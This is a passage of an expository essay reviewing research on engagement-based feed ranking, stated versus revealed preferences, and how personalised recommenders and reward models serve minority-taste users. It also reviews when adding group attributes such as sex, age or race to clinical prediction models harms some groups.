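| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

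Participants wanted to see 65% of the tweets in the ranked feed and 63% of those in the chronological feed, a slight preference for the ranking overall. But they did not want to see 22% of the political tweets in the ranked feed, compared with 16% of those in the chronological feed. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Time spent therefore favoured the ranking, while participants' answers were nearly neutral overall and negative about its political tweets.

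People sometimes engage with a political post because they object to it. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, a later audit, found that X's ranking promotes engaging posts that conflict with many users' values, especially those of Democrats. It suggests that Democrats reply to such posts to argue, and that the ranking learns from these replies to show them more. The audit did not test this explanation causally, but it is plausible because X's formula gives replies, including angry ones, far more weight than likes.

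Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by stated preference. They scored the roughly twenty tweets that each person had rated, giving 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and hostility and fewer partisan tweets, and it made readers happier.

Almost all the fall in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common. Readers' opinions of the other side were also no better after this feed than after Twitter's. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without this tilt towards the reader's own side.

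These re-ranking results are exploratory. Each person's pool had only twenty posts, and Twitter's ranking had selected about half of them. Civil posts by political opponents may have been scarce in that pool, but a platform could search for them. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

The ranking may also have depended on more than engagement. Tweets by Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, appeared 1,387 times in the ranked feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones. While the study was running, the news site Platformer reported that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied.

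### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that changed what people saw, whereas the Twitter audit measured reactions to existing feeds. In the experiment, 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube installed a browser extension. For six weeks, the extension hid posts and comments from a randomly chosen group of them if at least three in ten people would probably call the content toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. This removed about 7% of what the group would have seen.

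People in this group used the platforms a little less. An overall index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations, and time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%. They saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent part of the time they would have spent on the platforms on other sites, such as Reddit. Their posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

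If engagement measured welfare, this would mean that hiding abuse had made people worse off. The researchers tested this in a second experiment on 4,120 people. Those shown more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. The researchers also asked how much money people would want for reading similar posts in future. There was some sign that people wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, which suggests that the hateful post left them worse off. For a post with swearing, the difference was negligible, and people found it more entertaining than the same post without swearing.

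An advertising-funded company can therefore gain from posts that harm its users if those posts make people stay longer, as *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) shows. Harmful posts reduce what users will pay for a subscription, so a subscription service has no such incentive unless people value it because others use it.

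A later experiment found that hiding toxic posts made people's mental health worse. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, studied 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit and hid toxic posts from a random group for six weeks. Symptoms of anxiety and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar share of posts at random had no such effect. The result held in two waves, one during the 2024 US election campaign and one outside it.

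Loneliness rose too. The harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users and fewer from large accounts, and close to zero for people who mainly used Reddit. The researchers think that hostile posts often come from people's friends and political allies, so the filter removed part of users' social lives. The same paper cites two experiments in which people who deactivated Facebook before an election felt slightly better, by 0.09 and 0.06 standard deviations, so the findings don't show that the platforms are good for mental health overall.

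### The defence of revealed preference

The usual defence of inferring what people want from what they do is that the alternatives are worse. When asked what they want, people give answers that make them look good or that describe the person they would like to be. Answering also takes little effort, so anyone can ask for more climate reporting and never open it. And a company that overrides what people do because it thinks it knows better is being paternalistic.

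Milli's question is open to the complaint that people give up nothing by answering, because participants could say yes to every tweet. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), a study of young adults, gave each person a fixed number of coins to divide among kinds of content, which forced them to set priorities, as a real feed does. It compared these choices with what people engaged with during one minute on a mock feed of eight posts, and counted a gap when somebody engaged with low-quality news after giving it one coin or none. But a minute on a mock feed is weak evidence of what people want, so a gap could come from either the coin task or the feed.

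The Twitter participants seem to have reported their partisan preferences honestly. If they had wanted to seem fair-minded, they would probably have rejected attacks on their political opponents. Instead they kept about as many of these as the engagement ranking had chosen, and rejected attacks on their own side. Ranking by stated preference can therefore serve users more faithfully and still leave them with less contact with the other side.

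Paternalism is a fair objection to only some of these alternatives. A feed that follows a user's own answers does not overrule the user. The objection applies more strongly to Kleinberg and colleagues, who stipulate that the reflective self is the real one. Someone who enjoys an hour of silly videos after work may reasonably object that the self who enjoys them is real too.

The objection is strongest against the toxicity filter, which hid posts that users had not asked to have hidden. Designers who mean well can misjudge what people want as badly as designers who rely on engagement figures. Users who would have kept reading the posts were apparently getting something out of them, even if only knowing what their friends were arguing about.

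This is a reason to take behaviour seriously, but some behaviour is much better evidence of what people want than the rest. Buying something, following an account or deleting an app usually involves a decision. Uğurel and Yabe cite a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings brought consumers substantial gains over a list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. Economists normally calculate such gains from what people choose to buy, so the estimate itself assumes that choices reveal preferences. That assumption is reasonable for purchases, but much less so for minutes spent on a video that started playing by itself, which is the kind of evidence short-video services use to rank videos.

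## Learning from pooled data, and the users who differ from the majority

Even when a company has good evidence of what people want, such as purchases, it has little from any one person. A new subscriber to a video service has watched nothing on it, and a long-time subscriber has never tried most of the catalogue. Companies fill the gaps by pooling many people's data, which works well for people with common tastes. People with unusual tastes have fewer others like them in the data, and training usually gives their group less weight.

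### How training weights people

Training tries to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong a model's predictions are. The pooled loss adds up the errors over every recorded interaction:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(u,i)} \ell\big(y_{ui},\, f_\theta(h_u, i)\big)$$

Here $h_u$ is the history of user $u$, $f_\theta$ is the model's prediction for item $i$, $y_{ui}$ is what the user actually did, and $\ell$ is the penalty for the difference. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers that training adjusts, and all users share them. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025) built a model like this from the choices of two million Netflix subscribers among about 7,000 titles. Learning separate preferences for every subscriber would have taken too much computing, so they used one set of parameters to estimate any subscriber's taste from their viewing history.

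Sorting the users into groups gives the same sum in another form:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_g n_g \, m_g \, \bar\ell_g(\theta)$$

Group $g$ has $n_g$ people with an average of $m_g$ recorded interactions each, and $\bar\ell_g$ is the average error on those interactions. A group therefore counts for more if it has more people or if its members are more active.

A service might have 90 subscribers who like thrillers and 10 who like opera, all watching equally often. If a change to the model lowered the average error by 0.01 for the thriller fans and raised it by 0.08 for the opera fans, training would tend to make that change, because the total reduction (90 × 0.01 = 0.9) is larger than the total increase (10 × 0.08 = 0.8). If the opera fans watched three times as much, the increase would be 2.4 and training would tend to avoid the change. A group's share of the data matters only when reducing one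 group's errors increases another's. A large model with plenty of data on everyone could predict both groups well.

### Ninety thriller fans and ten opera fans

If the service shows everyone the same list, it should put a thriller first, which suits 90 people out of 100 but none of the opera fans.

Now suppose the service builds a user model for each subscriber. On each visit it offers one thriller and one opera, and people choose their favourite kind 80% of the time. Before a new subscriber has chosen anything, the service estimates a 10% chance that they are an opera fan, the share in the pool. Opera fans are four times as likely as thriller fans to choose an opera, so one opera choice moves the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. The service should still put the thriller first. A second opera choice moves the odds to 16:9, or 64%, and only then should the opera come first. A thriller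 fan gets the right list from the start.

| | Thriller fans with the right list | Opera fans with the right list | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared list | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 90 |
| User model after 2 choices | 86.4 of 90 | 6.4 of 10 | 92.8 |
| User model after 10 choices | 89.4 of 90 | 9.7 of 10 | 99.1 |

After two choices, the service misjudges an average of 3.6 people in each group, which is 4% of the thriller fans and 36% of the opera fans. Compared with the shared list, the opera fans are still much better off and the thriller fans are slightly worse off. A personalised system can therefore serve a minority worse than the majority and still be the minority's best available option.

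The example is a favourable case in one respect, because every visit offers an opera. A service that showed only its best guess would offer new subscribers only thrillers, so an opera fan among them couldn't choose an opera.

### The cost of finding out

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024), in *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, modelled this problem. On each visit the system shows two items, and the user picks one or leaves. In the main example, popular items are worth 1 to everyone. Niche items are worth −1 to most users but $(1-p)/p$ to the fraction $p$ who are fans, which is 9 if one user in ten is a fan and 99 if one in a hundred is. Leaving is worth 0. Each value also varies randomly, so people don't always choose the same way.

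Engagement in the model is the chance that the user picks something. With two popular items on the screen, that chance is 84% for everyone, including fans of niche items. Replacing one popular item with a niche item lowers it to 76% for most users. For a fan, it rises to nearly 100%, a gain of at most 16 percentage points however much the fan enjoys the item. Besbes and colleagues prove that when fans are rare enough, the policy that maximises engagement never shows a niche item, and so cannot identify the fans.

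Their alternative policy starts with one popular and one niche item. It keeps the niche item only while the user's choices suggest they could be a fan. When fans are very rare, non-fans see a niche item on about 1.1 visits on average before the system drops it. The table compares this policy with the engagement-maximising one. The left column is the weight the company gives each visit relative to the one before, so a company with a weight of 0 cares only about the current visit.

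| Weight on the next visit | Change in engagement | Change in user welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

For a patient company, maximising engagement loses about 35% of the welfare users could have had. The alternative policy recovers nearly all of that welfare with almost no loss of engagement. It uses only what people pick, without measuring welfare directly.

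The gain is large largely because the model assumes that the rarer fans are, the more they enjoy niche items. This keeps the average gain high even when hardly anyone benefits. With one user in a hundred a fan, lowering the value fans place on niche items from 99 to 9 would reduce the long-run gain from about 52% to about 4%. Real catalogues also contain thousands of niches, and showing somebody an opera reveals nothing about whether they like angling. The paper leaves the case of many niches for future work.

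The conflict with engagement also depends on how long the company waits before judging the policy. By the model's formulas, if one user in a hundred is a fan, the fans' extra picks make up for the lost ones after about sixty visits per user. If one in ten is a fan, six visits are enough. A company that judges too early will see the lost picks but not the extra picks that make up for them. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025), a survey of methods for matching recommendations to a user's range of tastes, notes that companies often run their experiments for only a few weeks.

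### Differences measured between users

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to recommend popular items too often. Abdollahpouri, Mansoury and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Recommendation*, studied which users it affects most. They used MovieLens 1M, a public dataset of about a million ratings of 3,900 films by 6,040 people, and counted a film as popular if it was among the 20% rated most often. Their "niche" users were the 20% of people whose histories had the smallest share of popular films. Niche users had rated more films on average than the other users, so they had more weight per person in the pooled loss.

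Researchers tuned four algorithms to similar accuracy and compared the films each one recommended with the films people had already rated. Popular films made up a larger share of the recommendations than of the rated films for all four algorithms. The difference in average popularity between recommended and rated films was largest for niche users.

Their measure exaggerates the contrast, though. It is the percentage change in popularity between a person's history and their recommendations. If 10% of all users have rated the typical film in a niche user's history and 30% have rated the typical recommended film, the change is +200%. For somebody whose typical film has been rated by 20% of users, the same recommendations produce a change of only +50%, so the niche user would score worse even if everyone received an identical list.

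Recommendations of more popular items aren't necessarily worse. *Calibrated Recommendations* describes a music study by Ungruh and colleagues in which the amount of popularity bias influenced what participants chose but had no significant effect on their satisfaction.

Other researchers have compared accuracy across demographic groups. Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *All The Cool Kids, How Do They Fit In?*, found that it differed between groups in a music dataset and a film dataset. Smaller groups sometimes, but not always, got worse recommendations, so group size alone does not explain the differences. Neophytou, Mitra and Stinson, in *Revisiting Popularity and Demographic Biases in Recommender Evaluation and Effectiveness*, repeated the analysis and found that recommendations were less useful for older users and for women, and more useful for people from countries with many users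 in the data. Women are a minority in commonly used datasets. According to Ungruh (2025), they make up about 28% of users in MovieLens 1M and 31% in LFM-2b, a music dataset, while people under 18 make up 4% and 8%.

These studies tested algorithms on old records by hiding some of a person's ratings and checking whether the algorithm recommended the hidden films. Recommending a film that the person would have loved but never came across counts as a mistake, and such films are more often obscure than famous. Attempts to repeat the finding about niche users on other data have produced conflicting results, largely because researchers set up the test differently.

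Experiments on a live service avoid this problem. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports one that Netflix ran on 8.5 million subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. Some subscribers kept the recommender as it stood at the start, while the others received every improvement that engineers released during the test. The improvements moved recommendations away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly to moderately popular ones. An index of how concentrated recommendations were on a few titles fell by 5.7%. Subscribers who received the improvements also watched 0.37% more hours and completed 1.3% more titles.

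The least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. Aridor and colleagues explain this with a model in which the recommender falls back on a very popular title when it has too little evidence for a less popular one, as the service did with the opera fan after one choice. Better algorithms need less evidence, but the most obscure titles still have too few viewers to learn from. The experiment grouped titles, not people, so it doesn't directly show how subscribers with the rarest tastes fared, but it suggests that technical progress has helped people with moderately unusual tastes more than those with very unusual ones.

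People who get poor recommendations may leave, which would shrink their share of the pooled data. *Stay or Stray* (2026) found in real-world data that close to half of the users who mostly chose niche items dropped out, compared with a quarter of those who mostly chose popular ones. At those rates, the service with 90 thriller fans and 10 opera fans would keep about 68 thriller fans and 5 opera fans, and the opera fans' share would fall from 10% to 7%. The next model would then give them even less weight. The dropout rates don't prove that the recommendations drove people away, because a catalogue with little opera in it would have the same effect.

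### Gains over a list of bestsellers

Without personalisation, many shops would show every customer the same list of bestsellers. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) studies a large randomised experiment in which the online retailer Wayfair showed some customers personalised rankings and others a bestseller ranking. The customers with personalised rankings looked at more products and bought more.

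Customers who buy more aren't necessarily better off, since a retailer can steer them towards whatever earns it the most. Donnelly and colleagues therefore used a model of how people search to estimate what the ranking was maximising and how much customers gained. They measured the gain as consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to the buyer and what the buyer pays. The ranking favoured profitable products to some extent, but *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* still finds that consumer surplus rose substantially.

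The thriller and opera example may explain the uneven gains that Uğurel and Yabe noted. Only the opera fans benefit from replacing the shared list, because it already suits everyone else. Something similar may happen in shops, where a person who wants the bestselling sofa gains little from a personalised ranking.

*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) provides some evidence for this from another Wayfair experiment, which covered nine million customers over two years. Customers shown personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought than those shown bestseller rankings, and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Products from smaller and more niche sellers were 15% more likely to appear near the top. That should help customers who want something unusual, though it is not a direct measure of their welfare.

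The gains depend on having data about the person. A first-time visitor to Wayfair gets the bestseller ranking because the company knows nothing about them. Korganbekova and Zuber also simulated what would happen if a browser deleted each customer's history after seven days without a visit, as Safari may do. The algorithm's accuracy fell by almost half, and it favoured popular products more. Estimated consumer welfare fell from $25 to $20. Customers who were most sensitive to price or found searching most burdensome lost the most. The simulation shows a drawback of a privacy rule, but it doesn't show that customers would choose to give up their privacy for $5.

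The evidence for personalisation is strongest when it is compared with the weakest alternative. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that ranking by popularity instead would reduce engagement on Netflix by 12%, but they decline to say precisely how much personalisation is worth to users. Most of these studies had authors who worked at the company being studied, which also supplied the data.

### Annotators who disagree

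Chatbot developers also pool data in preference fine-tuning, where people known as annotators pick the better of two answers to the same question. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts these choices, usually by assuming that

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}$$

An answer should win half of its comparisons with an answer that has the same score, and 73% of its comparisons with an answer that scores one point lower. The training loss adds up the errors over everyone's comparisons. Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

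The reward model has the question and the answers as input, but not who made the comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the choice but is missing from the model's input "hidden context". Their example is a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 students are well off and 20 are poor, and two answers are worth the following to them:

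| Answer | Well-off students (80) | Poor students (20) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the grant | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Gives more essay advice | 6 | 2 | 5.2 |

The essay advice wins 80% of the comparisons and gets the higher score, although the grant information is worth more on average. The well-off students lose one point if they have to read about the grant, while the poor students lose eight if they never hear of it. The comparisons don't capture this difference because they record which answer somebody preferred, but not by how much.

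Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by the average share of comparisons that each one wins. With only two answers, this ranking follows the majority. With more, it matches the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many rivals the voters place below it, and the majority's favourite can lose. Suppose 60 annotators rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, so the reward model ranks B first even though most annotators prefer A.

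| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, even though 60 of the 100 annotators rank A first. The minority gets its first choice because everyone else ranks B second. But without C in the comparisons, which nobody ranks first, A would beat B by 60 to 40.

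Annotators can exploit this. If the 60 who prefer A pretended to like C more than B, B's average would fall to 40% and C's would rise to 50%, so A would win with 60%. Well-off students could likewise keep grant information out of the chatbot's answers by ranking it last, whatever they really thought.

The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers equally likely to be compared, and a model that can give each answer any score. Real reward models have to generalise from limited data, so they will follow the Borda count only roughly. The reward model ranks answers by their average value if the disagreement is like random noise and affects every answer in the same way. But in general, no method can recover the average from comparisons alone, however many there are. Siththaranjan and colleagues also acknowledge that the average is not always the right target, because a few people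 with extreme preferences can dominate it.

The researchers also tested the effect of hidden context in real data. They used a reward model trained on a public dataset in which half the comparisons reflected which answer was more helpful and half which was less harmful, without labels to distinguish them. They gave the model pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model scored the harmful answer higher in 25% of cases, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness comparisons.

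The researchers then trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single score. In one version, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. A developer could treat such a drop as a warning that the annotators were judging by different standards, without knowing what those standards were. To act on the warning, the college chatbot's developer would still have to find out which students need to hear about the grant, perhaps by asking about income or fitting the answers to each student.

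## Personalising by group, and the groups that get worse predictions

A developer who suspects that different groups need different answers can ask people which group they belong to and tell the model. Clinical models routinely do this. Many use a patient's age band and sex, the intensive-care score SAPS II includes whether the patient has AIDS, and the Denver HIV Risk Score includes sexual practices. Patients who answer these questions expect a more accurate prediction in return.

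These groups have labels, unlike the opera fans, whom the video service could identify only from their choices. But using the labels can make a model's predictions worse for some groups.

### How a model uses a group attribute

A simple clinical model adds up points for symptoms and test results, and predicts illness if the total is above zero. The usual way to personalise it by sex and age is to add one adjustment for each attribute:

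$$\text{score} = \text{base} + \text{points for symptoms and tests} + a \cdot [\text{female}] + b \cdot [\text{young}]$$

Each bracket is 1 if the description fits the patient and 0 if it doesn't. This is called one-hot encoding. Training sets $a$ and $b$ to minimise the average error over all patients. Every woman gets the same adjustment for her sex, whatever her age, and every young person gets the same adjustment for their age, whatever their sex.

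*When Personalization Harms Performance* (Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun, 2022) uses an artificial example of 101 patients to show how personalising by group can go wrong. The model's only inputs are each patient's sex and age.

| Group | Ill | Healthy | Errors, generic model | Errors, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Young men | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
| Older women | 25 | 0 | 25 | 0 |
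| Older men | 0 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 51 | 50 | 24 |

The generic model cannot distinguish these patients, so it predicts the more common outcome, healthy, for everyone. The personalised model has to raise the score for being young to detect illness in young men, and for being female to detect it in older women. Young women get both adjustments and therefore the highest score, although none of them are ill. With a base score of −1 and adjustments of +2 each, older men score −1, young men and older women score 1, and young women score 3.

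No values of $a$ and $b$ give correct predictions for all four groups. Total errors are lowest when the model is wrong about the smallest group, here the young women. An extra term that subtracted 4 from young women's scores would remove all 24 errors. But a developer who looked only at the total would see errors fall by more than half and might not investigate further.

### Two conditions for fair use

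Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions that a personalised model should meet. Let $R_g$ be the error rate among members of group $g$, $h_g$ the personalised model when it receives that group's label, and $h_0$ the generic model. Then:

$$R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_0) \quad \text{for every group } g$$

$$R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_{g'}) \quad \text{for every group } g \text{ and every other group } g'$$

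The first condition, "rationality", requires each group to get predictions at least as good as the generic model's. The second, "envy-freeness", requires that no group would get better predictions if its members claimed to belong to another group. Groups are defined by combinations of attributes, such as women over 60. The paper calls the two conditions together "fair use", after the copyright rule that lets people use some material without the owner's permission.

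The personalised model in the example meets neither condition for the young women. The generic model makes no errors about them, and the personalised model would make none if they all said they were older men. A model that meets both conditions gives people no reason to lie or leave the question blank, at least if they care only about accuracy.

Sometimes a patient must undergo an invasive procedure to provide the information a model uses. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, imagine a model that predicts whether a cancer will go into remission and needs to know the type of tumour, which requires a biopsy. If the model fails the rationality condition for one type, patients with that type would have got a more accurate prediction without the biopsy.

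Neither condition requires equal accuracy across groups, which a developer could achieve by making predictions worse for the groups that get the most accurate ones. The conditions also don't require high accuracy, because they only compare models with one another. Both use group averages, so predictions may get worse for some members of a group even if the group as a whole benefits.

Both conditions assume that more accurate predictions are better for the patient, but whether they are depends on what the model predicts. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) cites an American health algorithm that relied on the cost of people's care and rated Black patients as less ill than equally sick white patients. A more accurate forecast of costs would not necessarily have corrected that.

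### Testing for harm

To check the conditions, a developer also trains the generic model and compares error rates on people whose data was not used to train either model. With six groups, this takes six comparisons with the generic model and thirty with other groups' predictions.

A group's error rate can differ between the models by chance, so the developer also needs a significance test. Personalisation harms a group if $R_g(h_g)$ is greater than $R_g(h_0)$. The test should therefore start from the assumption of no harm and look for evidence against it:

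$$H_0: R_g(h_g) - R_g(h_0) \le 0 \qquad\qquad H_1: R_g(h_g) - R_g(h_0) > 0$$

Rejecting $H_0$ is evidence that the group is worse off. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe a test for harm but print the subtraction in reverse, so rejecting their printed hypothesis would be evidence of a gain. A developer who wants to justify asking for HIV status should test for a gain, because failing to find harm doesn't show that anyone benefits, especially in a small group.

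### The sleep apnoea model

Suriyakumar and colleagues also trained models on the records of 1,152 real patients to screen for obstructive sleep apnoea, in which the airway repeatedly closes during sleep. The personalised version used one-hot encoding for sex and three age bands. The last column gives the change in each error rate as an approximate number of patients.

| Group | Patients | Error, generic | Error, personalised | Change in errors |
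|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% | −5 |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% | +1 |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% | −4 |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% | −1 |
| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% | +3 |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% | −5 |
| All | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% | −11 |

Overall error fell by one percentage point, but error rose by 2.6 points for women over 60 and by 2.8 points for men under 30. These figures are for the patients used in training, although the researchers say they saw the same effects on new patients.

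The harm in this table amounts to about four people. Suppose the two models disagreed about seven of the young men, with the personalised model wrong about four and the generic model wrong about three. If the models were equally good, the personalised model would still be wrong about four or more of the seven half the time. With numbers this small, the table is weak evidence that this model would harm young men in general, though it is good evidence that an average can hide losses.

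### Why some groups lose

The artificial example shows one cause, a missing interaction between attributes. Leaving out an interaction between group and symptom causes the same problem. If a symptom is a strong sign of disease in one group and a weak one in another, moving each group's score up or down by a fixed amount can't correct for the difference.

Another cause is choosing between models by their total error. In an example with two groups, a developer can add the group label and one of two test results to the model. The generic model makes 20 errors in each group. With the label and the first test, it still makes 20 errors in group A but only 5 in group B. With the label and the second test, it makes 10 in group A and still makes 20 in group B. The developer picks the first test because its total is lower, 25 errors against 30, so members of group A disclose their group without getting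 more accurate predictions.

Training on a small sample of a group can produce a model that predicts worse for that group than a generic model does. Suppose 52% of a group are ill, but a sample of 125 members happens to contain 60 ill people and 65 healthy ones. A model whose only input is the group label will learn to predict "healthy" for all of them. On the sample, it makes five fewer errors than a generic model that predicts "ill". Among 250 people drawn from the whole group, it makes ten more on average.

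Monteiro Paes and colleagues found something similar in a standard dataset of census records, using sex, race and immigration status as group attributes. One group of 265 non-white women seemed to gain 1.1 percentage points of accuracy on the training data, but the corresponding group in fresh data lost 1.2 points. Six of the eight groups lost accuracy in the fresh data, although only one loss was statistically significant. Overall accuracy still rose by 0.2 points, mainly because it rose for the largest group, which made up 60% of the people.

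A model can also pass the test and fail later, if the patients it meets in use differ from those in its training data.

### How common the problem is in clinical models

Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for violations in six clinical datasets. The tasks were to detect sleep apnoea or heart disease, or to predict which intensive-care patients would die. On each dataset they compared three types of model and three ways of including the group attributes.

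They described logistic regression with one-hot encoding as the standard set-up for clinical models. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum like the one above into a probability. In four of the six datasets according to the paper's text, or five according to its results table, this set-up gave at least one group a significantly higher error rate than the generic model did.

Some of these results may be false alarms. The researchers used a 10% significance level, and six independent tests at that level produce at least one false alarm 47% of the time when nothing is wrong. They recommend correcting for multiple tests, which means requiring stronger evidence from each one. Some samples were also tiny. The heart disease dataset had 181 patients, and the researchers kept about 36 of them for testing, split between four groups.

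The largest dataset, with more than 21,000 intensive-care patients, gives better evidence. Four of its six groups got significantly worse predictions, by up to 2.5 percentage points. Overall error on new patients rose by 0.2 points, so the attributes did not help even on average.

The other two ways of including the attributes can represent interactions. One gives each combination, such as older women, its own adjustment. The other, called decoupling, trains a separate model on each group's data. In the large intensive-care dataset, decoupling cut overall error by 3.2 points and one group's error by 20.8 points. It also removed every violation in one of two datasets on cardiogenic shock, in which the heart suddenly cannot pump enough blood. In the other dataset, giving each combination its own adjustment removed the violation for older men but created one for older women. Decoupling also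 leaves each model with fewer patients to learn from, and in one dataset it increased the error for HIV-positive patients over 30 by 10%.

### Kidney injury and race correction

Some clinical formulas adjust their results for the patient's race, a practice known as race correction. In 2020 Darshali Vyas, Leo Eisenstein and David Jones warned that race correction can harm patients, and urged doctors to check whether robust evidence supports it.

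Suriyakumar and colleagues ran such a check on a model that predicts death among patients with acute kidney injury. Their data covered 2,066 critically ill patients on continuous dialysis, about half of whom died. The personalised model used one-hot encoding for sex and race.

| Group | Error, personalised | Change from generic (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Black women | 55.5% | −3.5 |
| White women | 21.9% | −2.0 |
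| Women of other races | 20.4% | −6.6 |
| Black men | 29.4% | +2.7 |
| White men | 21.9% | −8.1 |
| Men of other races | 25.3% | +1.9 |
| All | 27.1% | −1.4 |

The increases for Black men and men of other races were statistically significant. Men of other races would have had an error rate 5.6 points lower if they had reported any other race. The model applies the same race adjustment to both sexes, which may be why it helped Black women and harmed Black men. The paper's text and table give different ranges for the changes, and the test data included only about 410 patients, so the directions of the changes are more reliable than their sizes.

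The personalised model was more accurate for Black women than the generic model, but it was still wrong more than half the time. Training a model only on Black women's data cut their error rate by more than 30 percentage points. A developer who checked only whether personalisation had made predictions worse would have missed this possible improvement, because the personalised model already did better than the generic one.

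Even where race improves a prediction, it may be a proxy for social conditions that affect health. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that including race can make differences in outcomes look like unchangeable facts about patients, which discourages people from addressing the cause. They recommend using race only when there is evidence of a gain. Hospitals would still need to record it to check how well a model works for each group, and should tell patients why they are recording it.

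### How many groups anyone can check

With enough attributes, verifying that every group gains becomes impossible. Each yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, so $k$ attributes create $2^k$ groups, with fewer people from the data in each.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues studied how reliably a test can tell whether at least one group loses accuracy or every group gains at least a chosen amount, such as one percentage point. They averaged the test's error rate over these two situations, so tossing a coin would be wrong 50% of the time. They proved that with 19 or more attributes and a required gain of one point, data on all 8 billion people alive would not be enough for a reliable test.

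Their formula puts the error rate at 97% or more for 19 attributes, which cannot be right for an average of this kind, because a coin toss does better. Cornelis and colleagues derived a version that never exceeds 50%. For $d$ groups of $m$ people each, the worst-case error rate of even the best test is at least:

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}\sqrt{\frac{(1+4\varepsilon^2)^m - 1}{d}}$$

For a required gain of one percentage point, this gives:

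| People in the data | Attributes | Groups | People per group | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3 | 8 | 6,250 | 20% |
| 50,000 | 4 | 16 | 3,125 | 40% |
| 8 billion | 18 | 262,144 | 30,517 | 28% |
| 8 billion | 19 | 524,288 | 15,258 | 49% |

The conclusion about 19 attributes still holds after the correction. The rows for 50,000 people matter more in practice, because few medical datasets are larger. Monteiro Paes and colleagues set the limit at three attributes for a dataset of that size, but under the corrected formula even three can be too many for a dependable answer.

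The difficulty comes from finding one harmed group among many. In the hard case used in the proof, a single group loses a point of accuracy and nobody knows which. With 19 attributes, if the two models disagreed about every person, more than 50,000 groups, or about one in nine, would look at least a point worse off by chance alone.

Real models' predictions match for most people, which makes harm easier to detect. An auditor may also know something useful about the data, such as that people aged 59 and 61 have similar risks. Checking one group named in advance, such as women over 60, also takes far less data than checking every group. The proof rules out a guarantee for every group when nobody knows anything about the data beforehand, but it does not show that most groups get worse predictions.

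### Predicting numbers, and explaining predictions

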